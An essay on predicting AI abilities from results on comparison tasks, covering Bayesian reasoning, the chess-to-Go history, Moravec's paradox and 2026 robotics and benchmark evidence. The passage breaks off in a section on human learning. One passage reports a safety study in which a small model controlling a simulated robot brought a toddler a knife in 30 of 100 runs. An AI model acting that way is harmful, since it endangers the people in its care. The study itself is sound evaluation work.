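# Picking the wrong comparison task when predicting what AI can do

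## When does one task tell us what AI can do on another?

People who want to know whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do a piece of work often can't test it, because a fair trial may cost too much or the system may not exist yet. So they reason from results on other tasks. They see that an AI has won at chess, passed a law exam or miscounted the letters in a word, and draw conclusions about whether AI can run a company or diagnose a patient. Newspaper stories, business plans and expert forecasts all contain such inferences, and many have turned out badly wrong.

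Predicting how AI will do on one task from its result on another involves a *comparison task*, where the result is known, and a *target task*, the one somebody wants a prediction about. It also relies on a *linking assumption*, the often unstated belief that success on the comparison task makes success on the target task more likely. For example, someone might hear that a program has beaten the world chess champion and conclude that programs will soon manage companies. The comparison task is chess, the target task is management, and the linking assumption is roughly that much of what it takes to win at chess is also needed to run a company. Nobody disputes the chess result, so if the conclusion is wrong, the linking assumption is at fault.

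### How far a result should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. Let T stand for "the AI can do the target task" and C for "the AI succeeds at the comparison task". Then

$$P(T \mid C)=\frac{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(C \mid T)\,P(T)+P(C \mid \text{not }T)\,P(\text{not }T)}$$

where the vertical bar means "given", so that P(C | T) is the chance of success on the comparison task given that the AI can do the target task.

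Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that a system can do the target task. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would have the ability and 80 would lack it. If 90% of the systems with the ability succeed at the comparison task, and 80% of those without it do too, the first group produces 18 successes and the second produces 64. Only 18 of the 82 successful systems can do the target task, so a success on the comparison task raises the forecast from 20% to just 22%. If only 10% of the systems without the ability succeeded, they would add 8 successes instead of 64, and the forecast would rise to 69% (18 out of 26).

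The forecaster saw the same success both times. The difference comes entirely from how often a system that cannot do the target task passes the comparison task anyway, and people tend to leave that rate out. For example, how much an AI's success at chess should change a forecast of whether it can run a company depends on whether there is some other way to get good at chess. An AI good enough to run a company may also be good at chess, but that only determines the 90%.

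The same arithmetic applies to failures. If 80% of the incapable systems pass the comparison task, 2 capable systems and 16 incapable ones fail it. A failure therefore nearly halves the forecast, from 20% to 11%, while a success barely changes it.

### Why the inference works for people

Teachers and employers reason like this about people every day and do fairly well. A simple model shows what has to hold for them to do so. In an *ability-difficulty model*, the chance of success rises with the solver's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. The usual version has a logistic formula:

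$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

Here *a* is the solver's ability, *d* is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and *e* is about 2.718. Psychologists call this the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A solver with ability 2 has a 73% chance of success on a task of difficulty 1, 95% at difficulty −1 and 12% at difficulty 4.

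If the model holds, success at a hard task is good evidence about every other task, because it raises the estimate of *a*, which raises the predicted chance of success on all of them. But the formula gives each task only one difficulty number, and a task's difficulty can differ between people and AI. Suppose the target task has difficulty −1 for people and difficulty 4 for an AI of ability 2. A forecaster who applies the formula correctly but uses the human difficulty will predict a 95% chance of success, when the AI's actual chance is 12%.

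Among humans, a single number summarizes ability fairly well. People have different strengths, but the AI researcher François Chollet notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that those who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on the others. He compares this with physical fitness, where people's results in sprints, marathons, swimming and sit-ups also correlate. That correlation reflects how human bodies work and need not hold for machines, since a motorcycle can outrun every sprinter but can't swim. Whether AI scores share a similar general factor is a separate question, with its own evidence.

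Nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet argues that a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general capacity that could also have been used to learn many other things, so the skill is a sign of the capacity. In Bayes' terms, the probability that a person gets good at chess without that capacity is low. For a machine whose designers put the skill in some other way, that probability could be anything.

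### Chess as the comparison task

For most of the twentieth century, people used chess as the comparison task. The historian Nathan Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, records that many people, including early computer scientists, considered chess ability a strong indicator of more general intelligence. Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, was careful about this. He wrote that a chess-playing machine would make people either admit that mechanised thinking was possible or "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

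Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built some of the first AI programs, wrote in a 1958 paper on chess programs that if someone built a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to Ensmenger, Simon was still using the line in 1973 to defend chess as a research subject. Also in 1973, Newell listed what chess involves according to studies of human players, including planning, means-ends analysis and several varieties of learning. It seemed that a program would need these abilities to win.

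Douglas Hofstadter proposed a stronger link between chess and general intelligence in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter speculated that any programs that could beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." This amounts to setting the chance of championship chess without general intelligence at about zero. By Bayes' rule, a chess champion would then have been near-proof of general intelligence.

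In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by the machine's designers, reports that it had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. At that rate, a three-minute search covers more than 20 billion positions, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon had put the number a human player considers for a move at well under 100. The chips scored each position on over 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, the team judged the search good enough and spent most of its time designing and tuning the scoring, with a grandmaster as consultant.

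None of this required the abilities on Newell's list. The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, before the 1997 rematch, that Deep Blue could not answer questions such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or even what checkmate was. It could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality". Davis thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and finding where the machine was weak. In the 1997 rematch, that was no longer enough to win at chess.

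John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was even less impressed. Early chess programs tried to discard unpromising moves without examining them, as people do. Programmers gave this up around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves, and a position offers only about 40 moves anyway. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that the field had substituted computing power for thought. He compared this to geneticists spending the century breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

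### Skill that money can buy

Chollet drew a general argument from the chess example. Newell was right, he argued, that chess involves planning and learning "in humans", but while a person with those abilities can use them to learn chess, there is no clear way to get from skill at chess to those abilities. In his view, developers can produce skill at any one task with either built-in knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's scoring features are an example of built-in knowledge. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a good response for each of many situations and, when a new one comes up, uses the response for the nearest stored situation. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without getting any closer to doing anything else.

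A less artificial example is OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he defines as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks are from the old. A forecaster can use the argument without accepting the definition. The more knowledge and data developers use to prepare a system for the comparison task, the more likely it is to pass without the target ability, and the weaker a pass is as evidence of that ability.

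Even so, developers who used built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data to give a system one skill may have given it the target skill the same way. Chollet's 2019 view that deep learning copes only with cases close to its training data also holds up poorly now, because general-purpose language models do many tasks that no developer trained them on individually. A high score does show that a system has the skill tested, but a forecaster still needs to know how the system got that skill before concluding anything about a different task.

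### Why chess did not carry over to Go

The method used in chess programs broke down in Go, even though Go looks like the easiest target task for them. Chess and Go are both two-player board games with no dice and no hidden information. A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies and the replies to those, then scores the positions at the ends of the branches. This method also worked for checkers and Othello. According to *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), when Deep Blue won, many people assumed that computer scientists would go on to build programs that could win at any game.

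Go was harder for programs than chess partly because it is a larger game. A chess player has roughly 40 moves to choose from, and a typical game lasts about 50 moves. In Go there can be more than 250 choices, and a game lasts about 350 moves. Schaeffer and colleagues thought judging who is ahead was a bigger problem. A chess program can get a fair idea by adding up the value of the pieces. A single Go stone is worth little, and the value of a position depends on which groups of stones will survive, which may not become clear until much later. Their figures for 2014 support this. Go on a nine-by-nine board has fewer possible positions than chess, about 10<sup>38</sup> against 10<sup>45</sup>, yet programs were superhuman at chess and only level with the best professionals at small-board Go. On the full board, they played at the level of a strong amateur.

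Even that progress came from a different method. From about 2005, Go programmers used Monte Carlo tree search, which can work without scoring positions. The program plays random legal moves for both sides from a position until the game ends, records who won, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random play after move A leads to a win 73% of the time and after move B 54% of the time, A looks better. The program then spends more of its simulations on the promising branches. Go programs improved by dropping position scoring, the part of the chess method on which the Deep Blue team had spent most of its last year.

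### Three ways to choose badly

Chess invited three separate mistakes, and it helps to keep them apart because a forecaster can avoid one and still make another.

Tasks that are harder for people need not be harder for machines, so human difficulty can be a poor guide to what AI can do. Chess was ranked among the hardest tasks for people, so a machine that played it seemed able to do everything people find easier. Moravec's paradox, the claim that what people find hard tends to be easy for computers and the reverse, would make the order of difficulty for machines nearly the opposite of the order for people.

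Another mistake is to judge tasks by surface resemblance, as with chess and Go. McCarthy gave a clearer example, "wide chess", played on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, because they break a position into regions and think about each in turn. The chess programs of 1997 treated the board as a whole, so they would have been unable to search the wider one deeply. Although the rules barely differ, a chess rating would be a good guide to how well a person plays wide chess but not to how well a program does.

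The last is to take whichever task comes to mind first. Chess had centuries of prestige and a championship that made the news. Reading print from an arbitrary page had no such championship, but it would have been a better comparison task for anyone wondering about general abilities. Around 1960 the researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser suspected that until programs could perceive patterns, successes in mechanical problem-solving would "remain isolated technical triumphs". Reading print tested whether machines could perceive patterns, and in the early 1960s they could manage little beyond uniform typescript.

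### Present ability and future ability

Forecasters often want to know what later systems will do, not just what a given system can do now. That requires a different linking assumption, one about how the whole field will develop. Deep Blue's win at chess is no evidence that Deep Blue could play Go, but it might be evidence that computers would one day win at Go, if the method extended to Go or if the success attracted money and researchers.

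In 1957, Simon made a prediction of this second kind, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A year later, based on early work with logic and chess, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the problem-solving power they had in mind. Their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) collected such cases and found a pattern of dramatic early success followed by sudden difficulty. In machine translation, researchers had quickly solved many problems and felt that a working system was close, but the problems that remained were the hard ones.

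Two leading researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to climb a tree was already making "tangible progress" toward a trip to the moon. He later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The objection is that a first step is evidence about the last one only if the same kind of step leads all the way. In the ability-difficulty model, an extrapolation is sound only if the target task lies further along the same scale and ability keeps growing until it gets there, and early success on easy tasks doesn't establish either condition.

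This was a sound criticism of Simon's timetable. Computers did win the chess championship and have since proved important new theorems, but decades later than he predicted. But Dreyfus also explained the stagnation in computer chess by how humans play. They "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they calculate anything, and Dreyfus held that programs fail where a game needs this kind of global awareness. Deep Blue succeeded without it. Like the optimists, Dreyfus had assumed that the human route to a skill was the only one, but in his case the assumption made the forecast too pessimistic.

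In 1997 Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. Hut had good reason to doubt that chess methods would work for Go, but any other method that worked would also prove his prediction wrong. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The people who had assumed in 1997 that computers would win at other games were right about Go, though AlphaGo owed little to the chess program they reasoned from.

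## Is what is hard for people easy for AI?

By the 1980s, several researchers suspected that people who saw chess as a sign of general intelligence had it nearly backwards about which tasks were hard for machines. In the best-known statement of this view, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was "comparatively easy" to get computers to match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them the abilities of a one-year-old "when it comes to perception and mobility".

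That sentence compares two groups of skills by how hard it was to build machines that had them. People now use "Moravec's paradox" for a much broader claim about everything people find hard or easy. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a version of it in 1994: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard."

### Why reasoning might be the easy part

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving the parts of the brain that handle perception and movement for about a billion years. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. Moravec concluded that reasoning isn't very difficult in itself and "just seems so when we do it". On this view, it is harder to build a machine that matches people at seeing than one that matches them at checkers, because evolution has made people very good at seeing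 but not at checkers.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best". Recognizing a face feels effortless, so it's natural to suppose that it is simple. Skills people are unaware of are also hard to program by hand, because nobody can write down rules they don't know they are following.

These explanations support only half of the broad claim. If old skills feel effortless and are hard to reproduce, some tasks that are easy for people will be hard for machines, but tasks that are hard for people won't necessarily be easy for machines. People didn't evolve to predict stock prices, for example, but stock prices may be hard for anything to predict.

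### A strong reading and a weak one

Suppose someone measured how hard many tasks are for people and for AI, then calculated the correlation between the two difficulties. It would be +1 if they rose together perfectly, −1 if one fell steadily as the other rose, and 0 if there was no such relationship. On the strong reading of Moravec's paradox, the correlation is clearly negative, while on the weak reading it is close to zero.

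If the strong reading is right, tasks that are harder for people are easier for AI, so a forecaster should expect AI to automate scientific research before it learns to fold clothes. If the weak reading is right, a forecaster can learn almost nothing about when a robot will fold clothes from the fact that people find it easy. Computers that play checkers well but can't walk fit both readings, so a few striking examples can't settle which one is right.

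### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, rebuilt the evolutionary argument from estimates of what the brain computes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome holds about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. Our genes therefore can't specify the contents of the brain. They can only specify things like its layout, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, and each person has to learn the rest. This corrects Moravec, who had described a billion years of experience as "encoded" in the brain.

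Erdil then compares the brain's learning with an AI system's training, and estimates that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations a second. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so the brain's training comes to between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leading AI systems in 2024 were already trained with more computation than that and much more data. Erdil argues that if the brain is still better at some tasks, it must have better algorithms for them.

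Natural selection would have produced unusually good algorithms only for skills that are old and greatly affected survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it is of little use when the rest of the species is bad at it, and computers exchange information much faster than people do. The kind of reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new.

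Erdil also explains why the result surprises people. People differ little in traits that have been under strong selection for a long time. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbor's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. People judge how hard a task is partly by how far the best performers surpass everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, which Erdil thinks is the exact opposite of the true order.

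This implies that among tasks people have practiced for the same length of time, AI should first automate those with the largest gap between the median person and the best. It should also automate a task earlier if it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

Erdil applied this to jobs, predicting that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early, along with software engineering, writing novels, composing music and digital art. AI should also be able to do large parts of senior management early, although Erdil expected laws and social norms to keep people in those posts. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons should take longer to automate because it requires dexterity. Working in person is not enough to delay automation, since teachers and pharmacists do that without needing especially fine perception or movement.

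The forecast for mathematics has held up well, as AI systems have since proved famous conjectures. But the rule about gaps has obvious exceptions. Nearly every adult can add two single-digit numbers, so the gap between the median person and the best is tiny. The rule would therefore predict that machines learn this task late, but computers could do it from the start. Erdil admits that the gap is an imperfect proxy and offers it as one signal among many.

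Erdil also rejects the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, so the same tasks should be hard for both, but the peculiar mix of abilities that natural selection favored hides the connection. His view differs from both readings of the paradox. It implies that human difficulty would again be informative to a forecaster who corrected for evolutionary history.

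### How choosing examples can create a paradox

In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then plotting the results. He argued that researchers who say the paradox holds up are thinking only of the tasks that people in their field find interesting.

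Many tasks are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. People rarely discuss these because programmers solve them every day. Many other tasks seem hard for both, such as predicting which songs will be hits or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. People rarely discuss these either, because researchers make almost no progress on them.

That leaves the tasks that are easy for people or AI but hard for the other. Playing soccer is easy for people and hard for AI, which makes it a good research problem, because people show that it can be done. Searching the web is hard for people and easy for computers, so companies invest heavily in doing it better. If researchers talk mainly about tasks like these, what is hard for people will seem easy for AI, and vice versa, whether or not this is true of tasks in general.

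To see how large this selection effect could be, suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four possible groups. Suppose also that researchers discuss 90 tasks from each group where people and AI differ, but only 10 from each group where they agree.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | 100 tasks, 10 discussed | 100 tasks, 90 discussed |
| **Hard for people** | 100 tasks, 90 discussed | 100 tasks, 10 discussed |

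Half the tasks here are hard for people and half are hard for AI, so the correlation equals the share of tasks that are hard for both or easy for both, minus the share that are hard for only one. Among all 400 tasks, that is 50% minus 50%, or zero. Among the 200 that researchers discuss, it is 10% minus 90%, or −0.8. This negative correlation comes entirely from which tasks researchers discuss.

The same kind of selection can even reverse a positive correlation. Suppose each group where people and AI agree had 150 tasks and each group where they differ had 50. The true correlation would be +0.5. If researchers discussed only 10% of the tasks in each group where people and AI agree, but 90% in each group where they differ, they would discuss 15 tasks from each agreeing group and 45 from each differing group. The correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.5.

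The −0.8 is the wrong number for a forecaster to use, even if only the interesting tasks matter. Whether a task is interesting in this sense depends on how well AI does at it, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. In the first example, 90% of the discussed tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, but a new task that is hard for people, drawn from the full 400, has a 50% chance of being easy for AI.

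An earlier post on an AI forum reached much the same conclusion with an argument about memory. Its writer blamed the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A computer that wins at chess but can't recognize a cup is more memorable than one that adds small numbers. The post listed drawing simple shapes as easy for both people and computers, and protein folding and geopolitical forecasting as hard for both. It concluded that how hard a task is for people has little or no correlation with how hard it is for computers, which is the weak reading.

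Protein folding has since become a poor example, because DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most protein structures well. So which group a task belongs to can change over time. Someone replying to the post also objected that tasks don't all lie on one scale of difficulty. Within one kind of task, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI may correlate almost perfectly. For example, multiplying longer numbers takes more work for both a person and a computer, even though it's all trivial for the computer. Human difficulty might therefore be a useful guide only when comparing tasks of the same kind.

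A list of striking cases, however long, is therefore not evidence for the strong reading. The true correlation could still differ from zero, since the 100 tasks per group are an assumption and nobody has counted the real ones.

### Is reasoning one skill?

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. When Moravec wrote that reasoning was easy for computers, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which could work out how to stack blocks in a given order. Such programs, which manipulate symbols by fixed rules, do well in narrow, closed settings like chess, where someone can write out every rule, but tend to break down elsewhere. IBM's Watson, a later example, excelled in a narrow demonstration but failed in real-world use.

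Outside closed settings, reasoning takes common sense, which people who believe in Moravec's paradox usually list as easy for people and hard for AI. They can't consistently say that reasoning is easy for AI if it depends on something they consider hard. Narayanan suspects that reasoning may be evolutionarily new but builds on what animal brains have learned over hundreds of millions of years, so there may be no abstract reasoning skill that can be learned separately. In his view, the limits on AI reasoning have less to do with biology than with things like whether a verifier exists.

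This is a good objection to Moravec's choice of examples, since checkers and block-stacking say little about practicing law. The broader suggestion, that AI can't acquire reasoning without the abilities animals evolved first, looks weaker now that language models can prove famous conjectures while still misreading pictures that any adult would understand. Mathematical reasoning may rest on some of those older abilities, but apparently not on all of them.

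### Computer vision after 2012

Vision was one of the two abilities Moravec named, and for decades it was a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, AI got much better at tasks such as recognizing objects. The advance came from deep learning, in which neural networks with many layers learn from examples instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Deep learning also avoids Minsky's problem, because a network can learn to recognize cats from labeled photographs even if nobody can explain how people do it.

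Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published *Mind Children*, but researchers lacked the computing power of graphics processors. By 2010, they had only recently begun to use those for AI. A forecaster that year who relied on the strong reading would have expected vision to stay hard, just before it stopped being hard. People later dropped vision from the list of examples, which is another example of the selection effect.

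The episode also fits poorly with Erdil's version, which cites the arrival of fluent chatbots before self-reliant robots as evidence that evolutionarily new skills are easier to automate. Seeing is far older than language, yet machines got good at recognizing objects roughly a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation. Erdil could answer that labeled photographs provided plenty of data, a factor his account allows for. But if enough data can outweigh hundreds of millions of years of selection, a forecaster should consider how much data is available for a skill before considering how old the skill is.

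The other possible defense of the paradox is that recognizing objects is only part of vision. People also count things, follow lines through a tangle and see which of two objects is in front, and AI models are still unreliable at these tasks. On this view, the paradox still holds for some of the tasks it used to cover, but a forecaster could not have predicted which ones from how hard they are for people, because people find it easy both to name the animal in a photograph and to count the mugs on a table.

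### Robots in 2026

Robotics has been better evidence for Moravec. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that in 1961 Heinrich Ernst already found it very hard to get a robot to handle objects with its arms and hands. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects forecasts from optimists who kept expecting faster progress, including a Wall Street analyst's view in 1983 that "the real market for personal robots is ten years away" and a South Korean minister's prediction in 2005 that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020. Applying Moravec's paradox to household robots would have produced a more accurate forecast than either.

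Narayanan calls this false comfort, because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in vision. Something like this seemed to be happening in autumn 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, on September 3, and the following week an employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, judged the painting "astonishingly good" after five attempts.

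*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) was a more systematic test, in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times, then attempted each task in ten new scenes, carrying over only the notes and code it had written. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 runs, and the next best succeeded in 43.

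The results by task don't fit either order of difficulty. In every navigation run, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, so the models passed the test of mobility, which Moravec had considered nearly impossible for computers. Most models also played a given melody on a toy piano in most runs. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. An adult finds walking, loading a dishwasher and putting laundry in a machine about equally trivial, so nobody could have predicted from human difficulty which of them the models would manage.

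Specialized robot models also have an uneven record. On November 10 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot using DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports a 96% success rate but notes that the company did not disclose the number of trials or the robot's speed. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from 智东西, gives DeepMind's figures for single tasks. Success rates rose from 0% with the previous model to 93% for closing a toolbox lid and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

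Its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, was much better at unscrewing a light bulb than at screwing one in, though for a person these are nearly the same task. According to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a robot using it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

Some of the difficulty lies in the robot's body. Steve Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, notes that a human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has some 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands match it in one respect, but none match its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A robot with good software may still drop a plate because its fingers are inadequate, and that failure isn't evidence that the task is hard for AI.

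Newman's other reasons concern software. Robots must, for example, make sense of a cluttered scene, replan when a bolt sticks or a child runs in, and know where a household keeps its supplies. He adds that language models had the web and a substantial fraction of all books to learn from, whereas the physical world brings additional challenges. Robots are therefore weak at skills that evolved long ago and for which there is little training data. Moravec's explanation and a shortage of data both predict this weakness, so evidence from robotics can't distinguish them, though evidence from vision could.

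Understanding a situation in words doesn't guarantee understanding it through a robot's camera. Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave Claude models the same everyday situations as written scenarios and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful and harmless in writing, but when controlling the robot, one small model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be different.

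Tests in October 2026 on a simulation platform called RoboColiseum showed a similar split. 新智元 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that general-purpose models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. It succeeded once it was instructed to hold the handles.

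How long these weaknesses will last is uncertain. Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, combines many robot benchmarks into one index. In its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed rival grew more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4-fold over the previous year. The top two systems were general-purpose language models. But on the hardest tasks of one benchmark that uses real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Playground calculates that within a year the success rate would rise to nine in ten at the recent pace, but only to about a quarter at the pace of the past two years.

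Under those two projections, Moravec's claim about plumbers could hold for another decade or fail quite soon. AI can already walk, at least in simulation, just as it can already recognize objects. It would be unwise to assume the remaining motor skills are safe from automation just because they are easy for people.

### An exam built from failures

Some of the newest evidence seems to directly support the strong reading. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They also gave people the 315 candidate questions from which they developed the exam. They ranked 19 kinds of question by people's accuracy and by the models' accuracy, and the correlation between the two rankings was −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction,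 which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest.

Kelly and colleagues chose these questions selectively, though, starting from mistakes by AI models that had spread on social media. They added a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The question also had to be easy to explain, need no expertise, and have "shock value", meaning that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. They later dropped questions that fewer than three of four people solved. Almost all of the final exam therefore falls into one of Narayanan's four groups, the tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

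The −0.64 figure uses people's results on all 315 candidate questions, but models' results on only the 136 that the researchers kept and expanded into the exam. Dropping the questions people failed probably did not create the pattern, since the five models used to screen the questions showed the same order of accuracy across broad categories on all 315. But the requirement that at least one model fail each question could still have produced part of it. Models are very good at short logic problems, so a question writer may have to make one long or fiddly before a model fails it, which will also make it harder for people working with only pen and paper. For a counting question, an ordinary picture of overlapping keys may be enough. The questions would then be harder for people in exactly the areas where models are strongest. Kelly and colleagues don't report how people and models compare on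 questions chosen without regard to AI failures, so we can't tell how much of the −0.64 would remain.

The negative relationship nearly disappears within the final exam. The models averaged 89% on the starting questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three had solved. Kelly and colleagues conclude that agreement among people does not predict models' accuracy. This result is what one would expect from the weak reading, although the filter left only a narrow range of human difficulty to compare.

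The exam also shows how quickly what is hard for AI changes. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions between May and July 2026, and the five best models, all released later, answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. This is partly because a question could qualify for the exam if the five original models failed it just once in 20 attempts combined. The models look less dependable when they have to be right every time. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model tried each variant four times. The top five models got all 16 answers right in an average of 86% of the groups.

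Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer barely helped. When the researchers cut one model's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. The models therefore have a weakness that fits Moravec's description, although the exam can't show how common such weaknesses are among tasks that people find easy.

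A second benchmark shows how much AI scores depend on how the questions are filtered. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gathered 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, then removed those that AI models had already mastered. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, even though it got three tries at each question and needed only one to be right. On Google's exam, which includes text questions, the same model scored 96.8% with a single try. Both sets of questions are easy for people, yet the scores are far apart, so neither can be taken as AI's overall success rate on things people find easy.

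### What a fair test would need

The evidence better supports the weak reading, that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Vision and walking are easy for people and were thought to be hard for machines until machines learned to do them. Robots and language models still fail some tasks that people find easy, but they manage others that people find equally easy. A negative correlation on one exam supports the strong reading, that what is harder for people is easier for AI, but the exam used questions chosen because models had failed them. Even the weak reading needs a limit, since harder versions of the same task are often harder for both people and AI.

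A fair test would have to choose its tasks before anyone looked at how AI does on them. Researchers could use a list made for another purpose, such as a log of everything a sample of people did in a week, which would include the dull tasks that both people and AI find easy. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as one task. Multiplying two three-digit numbers could count as one task or as several hundred thousand, one for each pair of numbers, and that choice would change the correlation between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI.

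Testing whether what is hard for people is easy for AI requires one measure of human difficulty, and the available ones disagree. In the Google study, three out of four people made a mistake when listing the capital letters in a sentence, so the task is hard by failure rate, but few people would call it hard, and they could do it in about a minute. Erdil's measure, the gap between the median person and the best, might give a third answer. People and AI should also work under the same conditions, because a calculator makes arithmetic much easier for a person.

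Each score for how hard a task is for AI would need a date, and for physical tasks the test would have to separate the limits of the software from those of the robot's hands. These scores would still measure only what existing systems can do. Moravec's original claim was about how hard it is to give a computer an ability, so testing it would also require recording how much computing power, data and research each ability took to develop.

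## How do people generalise from what they have seen an AI do?

Experiments since 2023 suggest that people give a good deal of weight to how hard a task is for humans when they predict how an AI will do on it. A forecaster should give this little weight if it is a poor guide to how hard the task is for AI. In most of these experiments, participants see an AI succeed or fail at one task, then predict how it will do on another or decide whether to use it.

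### The letters in "strawberry"

ChatGPT passed an exam from a Wharton MBA course but miscounted the r's in "strawberry", a mistake almost no adult would make. Someone who hears about both results may wonder whether the exam was a fluke. The economists Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) modelled the reasoning behind such doubts in *Human Learning about AI*.

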